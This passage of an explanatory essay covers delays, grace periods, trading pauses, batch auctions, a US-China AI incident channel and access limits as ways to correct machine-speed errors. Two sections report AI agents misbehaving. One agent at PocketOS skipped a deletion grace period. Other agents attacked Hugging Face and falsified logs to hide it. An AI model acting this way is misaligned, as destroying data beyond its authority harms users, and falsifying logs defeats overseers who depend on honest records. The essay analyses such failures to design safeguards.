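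The defender could make the last kind of evidence possible by publishing a digital fingerprint of each record when it makes the decision. If it later releases a record, the rival can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has altered the record. But the record may also reveal how the defender detects intruders.

A quick admission can also get the cause wrong. India first blamed a technical malfunction, but in August 2022 its air force dismissed three officers after the inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures. Changing the stated cause can make an honest state look dishonest. An agent that has just found an error can avoid this by reporting what it did and that it is reversing the action, and explaining the cause later.

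Speed can also reduce a rival's trust. The slow defender in the earlier example makes 2.4 mistakes a day, while the fast one makes 240. A government might accept two or three explanations a day, but it would have trouble checking 240, and an attacker could hide a deliberate block among them. Even if every admission is true, the rival may conclude that the defender is lying or too unreliable to tolerate.

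An admission of error, even if true and well documented, must reach a person or system that can act on it. If the rival's automated system retaliates for every block without reading messages, the admission has no effect until a person sees it. A system that can read the message still needs permission to stop retaliating, and its operators may refuse because an attacker could send the same message to make it stop.

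## Delays and rules that give correction time

A defender that needs 18 seconds to lift a mistaken block can't outrun a system that retaliates within one. The defender would do better if the retaliation had to wait. Suppose both sides hold every countermeasure for a fixed time D after the act that provoked it, and drop it if the other side has reversed the act by then. In the earlier race model, with corrections arriving at rate m and reactions at rate q, the correction comes too late with probability

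e^(−mD) × q/(m + q)

When both sides are fast, the defender takes an average of 18 seconds to correct an error and the rival takes 36 to react. The rival still reacts first often enough to foreclose 3.3 corrections an hour. A one-minute hold cuts this to about 0.12 an hour, or one every eight hours. Speeding up both sides equally improves the defender's odds of correcting an error in time only if there is a hold, because the hold stays the same length while corrections get faster. A defender that needs 30 minutes per correction gains almost nothing from the extra minute.

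### Checking before commitment

An agent can delay its own actions without anyone's agreement by holding every outward act until its checks end, like the defender that held back a warning for two seconds. Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, offers its customers a similar delay. Abdelwahab explains that changes a customer makes in the dashboard collect in a list and take effect only when the customer deploys them. Until then, the customer can compare the proposed setup with the current one and discard individual changes. Abdelwahab acknowledges that agents tend to use the programming interface instead of the dashboard.

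Delays also hold up correct actions. Suppose the fast defender orders 1,000 blocks, 10 of them wrong, and a two-second check catches four of the ten without raising false alarms. Each wrong block did 55 units of harm in the earlier example, so the check prevents 220 units. It also leaves 990 real attackers unblocked for two seconds each, or 33 minutes in total. The check is worthwhile if each unblocked attacker does less than 400 units of damage an hour.

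How much an attacker can do in two seconds varies widely. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, gives examples in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after first getting in to reach another machine or gain higher privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds. SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm, doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds, so it would have grown by 18% during a two-second hold and reached nearly every vulnerable machine during a ten-minute wait for evidence.

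The 29-minute average is only a rough guide. The security blog flyingpenguin agrees with Hutchins's recommendations but objects that he accepts this average while rejecting CrowdStrike's reported 89% rise in attacks by AI-using groups, even though both figures come from the same data and have the same selection bias.

Hutchins recommends acting first on alarms that rarely go off by mistake, such as one for an attempt to copy stored passwords from a computer's memory. He would disconnect the machine and lock the account as soon as such an alarm goes off, because staff can always reconnect a machine but can't undo a ransomware attack. The network defender could likewise immediately isolate the server on its own network that the scan reached, but wait for evidence before blocking the rival's network.

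### Forty-eight hours to change one's mind

A grace period delays the effect of an act that the agent has already ordered. This gives other people a chance to notice the error, and they may know things that the agent doesn't. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the company does this for storage volumes:

1. When someone asks to delete a volume, the server checks that the person is an administrator and, if they have set up two-factor authentication, makes them complete it.
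2. A background program sets the deletion for 48 hours later, marks the volume as awaiting deletion and emails the administrators.
3. The program waits for a signal or for the 48 hours to run out. The system it runs on keeps a full history of events, so the wait survives crashes and restarts.
4. If someone cancels, the program clears the deletion date and restores the volume.
5. If nobody does, a second program destroys the data on disk and then tidies up the records.

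If something fails during the wait, the program clears the deletion date and reports the failure, so the data stays in place. But there are two ways around the delay. A signal can override the wait as well as cancel it, and the server deletes the volume at once if the request lacks the instruction to delay or doesn't identify the user and the change. A grace period protects against a mistaken agent only if the agent can't skip it, and the agent at PocketOS in effect skipped it.

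A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent helps only with errors that someone notices in time. If the chance of noticing a wrong deletion stays constant over time and people take 12 hours on average, they notice 98% of wrong deletions within the 48 hours. If they take a month on average, they notice 6%. During the delay, the company has to store data that its customers don't want, and a customer who urgently needs to destroy leaked data has to wait.

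A network defender can use a grace period when deleting its old logs. It could also announce a block a minute before imposing it, which would give an innocent rival time to explain its scan. But a real attacker would get the same warning, so the defender would have to be sure the attacker couldn't do much in that minute.

### A five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The official account of this flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Stop-loss orders made part of the fall self-reinforcing. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. In the main futures contract on the S&P 500 index, stop-loss orders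 for about 400 contracts drove the price down the last 6 points in 5 milliseconds.

A program that the Chicago exchange CME uses to detect such cascades halted trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that traders can submit new orders during the pause, and the exchange matches them against the stop-loss orders still waiting. Trading resumed slightly higher, at 1,056.75 points, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

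The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, although we can't know what would have happened without it. Five seconds is too short for most people to reassess a market, so programs probably placed many of the orders that ended the fall. If so, the case supports the counterargument, because fast machines could use a pause that would have been too short for slower ones. However, the recovery was incomplete. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA reports that far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

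The pause also covered only one contract. Some individual shares kept falling on other exchanges after the futures had begun to recover, and a few traded for a penny. US stock exchanges later introduced five-minute pauses for any share whose price moves too fast. During these pauses, traders can submit and cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't execute any. Two governments could adopt a similar rule under which, during a pause, each side may lift blocks but not impose new ones. However, a real attacker could trigger the pause to keep the defender from responding.

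### Why a batch removes the value of a microsecond

A pause interrupts trading only in an emergency. Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges delay all trading slightly by holding an auction at fixed intervals, for example every tenth of a second. Take the earlier market maker that offers a share at £10.01 when news raises its value to £10.05:

1. The news comes 40 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond interval.
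2. A sniper's order to buy at £10.01 reaches the exchange first, and the market maker's cancellation follows 10 microseconds later. In continuous trading the sniper would already own the share, but here the exchange has only stored the order.
3. At 100 milliseconds the exchange looks at all the orders together. The market maker has withdrawn its offer, so the sniper can't buy from it at the old price.

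The sniper's lead matters only if the news comes so late in the interval that the sniper's order makes it into the auction but the cancellation doesn't. With a 10-microsecond lead and a 100-millisecond interval, this happens with one piece of news in 10,000.

The auction also protects a market maker that doesn't notice the news. Every trade in an auction happens at a single price, set where supply meets demand. If two snipers want the share, each gains by outbidding the other until the price is close to £10.05, so the market maker sells for about what the share is worth. This matters because the owners of stale quotes in London usually didn't try to cancel them.

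The drawback of batch auctions is that traders get no new prices between them. Taiwan's stock exchange had shortened its interval from 25 seconds to 5 by 2014 and switched to continuous trading in 2020. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* summarizes research finding that, after the switch, shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. Faster traders also captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. This is evidence against batching, but a five-second interval is fifty times as long as the one Budish and colleagues suggest. In the same review, Aldridge also ranks batch auctions below continuous exchanges for traders' overall welfare, though that ranking comes from her own simulation.

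A hold would suit the network defender better than batches. Suppose two governments agreed to answer blocks only at the start of each minute, and only if the block was still up. A mistaken block made one second before the minute would leave one second to correct it, while a one-minute hold that starts with each block would always leave the full minute. Batching is most useful when many opponents race each other, but the defender usually has to worry about only one. Countermeasures also have no price that competing opponents could bid up.

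### A channel for AI incidents

A government can also tell its rival directly that an act was unintended. In late September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up what the Chinese foreign ministry called a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). They also agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

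VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on how such a channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

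Each of these steps adds waiting time. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and until then the US government could not have admitted anything through a channel. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. A government that relied on such logs could unknowingly give its rival a false account. A channel like this may calm a dispute that lasts for days, but it can't stop a countermeasure that a program launches within a second, so the two sides would also need a hold on such countermeasures.

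Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. No public report up to late November seems to show the incident channel operating.

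Even if a channel worked, a rival might doubt an admission made through it. The channel would also require governments to reveal something about their systems, and Triolo thinks its survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

### The danger of waiting alone

Any of these delays can hurt a side that waits while its rival doesn't. Suppose a side that acts at once gains f if its rival waits, and the rival loses f. Suppose also that each side that acts at once makes mistakes that reduce both sides' results by e. With f = 3 and e = 2, the outcomes for sides A and B are as follows, with A's result first.

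| | B waits | B acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| A acts at once | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores one point more by acting at once, whatever the other does, so both act at once and lose 4 points. In practice, China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA.

An exchange can solve this problem because every order has to pass through it. If the exchange executes nothing until the auction, even the fastest trader has to wait. Railway can likewise enforce a grace period because the data is on its machines. But traders can avoid an exchange's rule if they can trade elsewhere. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that when European regulators reviewed venues that held periodic auctions alongside continuous markets, they found that 99.9%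 of the orders took their prices from other markets.

Two governments have no exchange between them to enforce waiting, so a treaty has to rely on what each can do to the other. If they face this choice repeatedly, each can threaten to stop waiting permanently once the other breaks the rule. The side that breaks it gains 1 point once, then loses 4 in every later round. Waiting is then the better choice as long as each round has at least a 20% chance of being followed by another.

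This works only if each side can see the other's breaches. A government can fairly easily tell whether its rival delayed countermeasures. If its traffic stops one second after its own mistake, the rival probably didn't wait. Human involvement in a decision is much harder to observe, since a program could be set to pause for thirty seconds, as if an officer were deciding. Nobody can enforce a delay on secret intrusions that the victim never traces, or on a first strike that destroys the other side's ability to respond. A treaty also doesn't bind criminals, and Chan told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

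### Limits on reach

A side can change this game without anyone's agreement by reducing what its rival gains from moving first. If f falls from 3 to 1 while e stays at 2, the defender does better by waiting, whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, the defender loses 1 point by acting at once and nothing by waiting. If the rival acts at once, the defender loses 4 points by doing the same and 3 by waiting.

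Hutchins argues for this kind of protection. He points out that if an organization takes 30 minutes to remove an intruder, an average attacker who needs 29 will succeed even if an AI system recognizes the attack within a millisecond. He would rather limit what an intruder can reach. One Windows feature keeps password data in a protected area that an intruder can't read even after taking over the machine. Another gives each computer a different administrator password, so a stolen one opens only one machine. Firewalls can also stop office computers from connecting to each other when they have no reason to. These barriers work however fast the attacker is, because they don't depend on the defender responding in time. Hutchins also believes that few attackers use AI yet, which may soon be out of date, but his case for barriers doesn't depend on it.

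The same limits contain an agent's own mistakes. Railway advises customers to give each access token only the permissions it needs. In the earlier example, the fast defender's wrong blocks did 550 units of harm an hour and the slow defender's did 55. If the fast defender could block only single machines, and this cut the harm from each wrong block by 90%, its total would also be 55, even if it got no better at detecting or reversing errors.

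MalwareTech acknowledges that executives often see such protections as slow to install, expensive and disruptive. Limits on an agent also take away powers it may need. A defender that can block only one machine at a time makes smaller mistakes, but it may be unable to stop an attack from thousands of machines at once.
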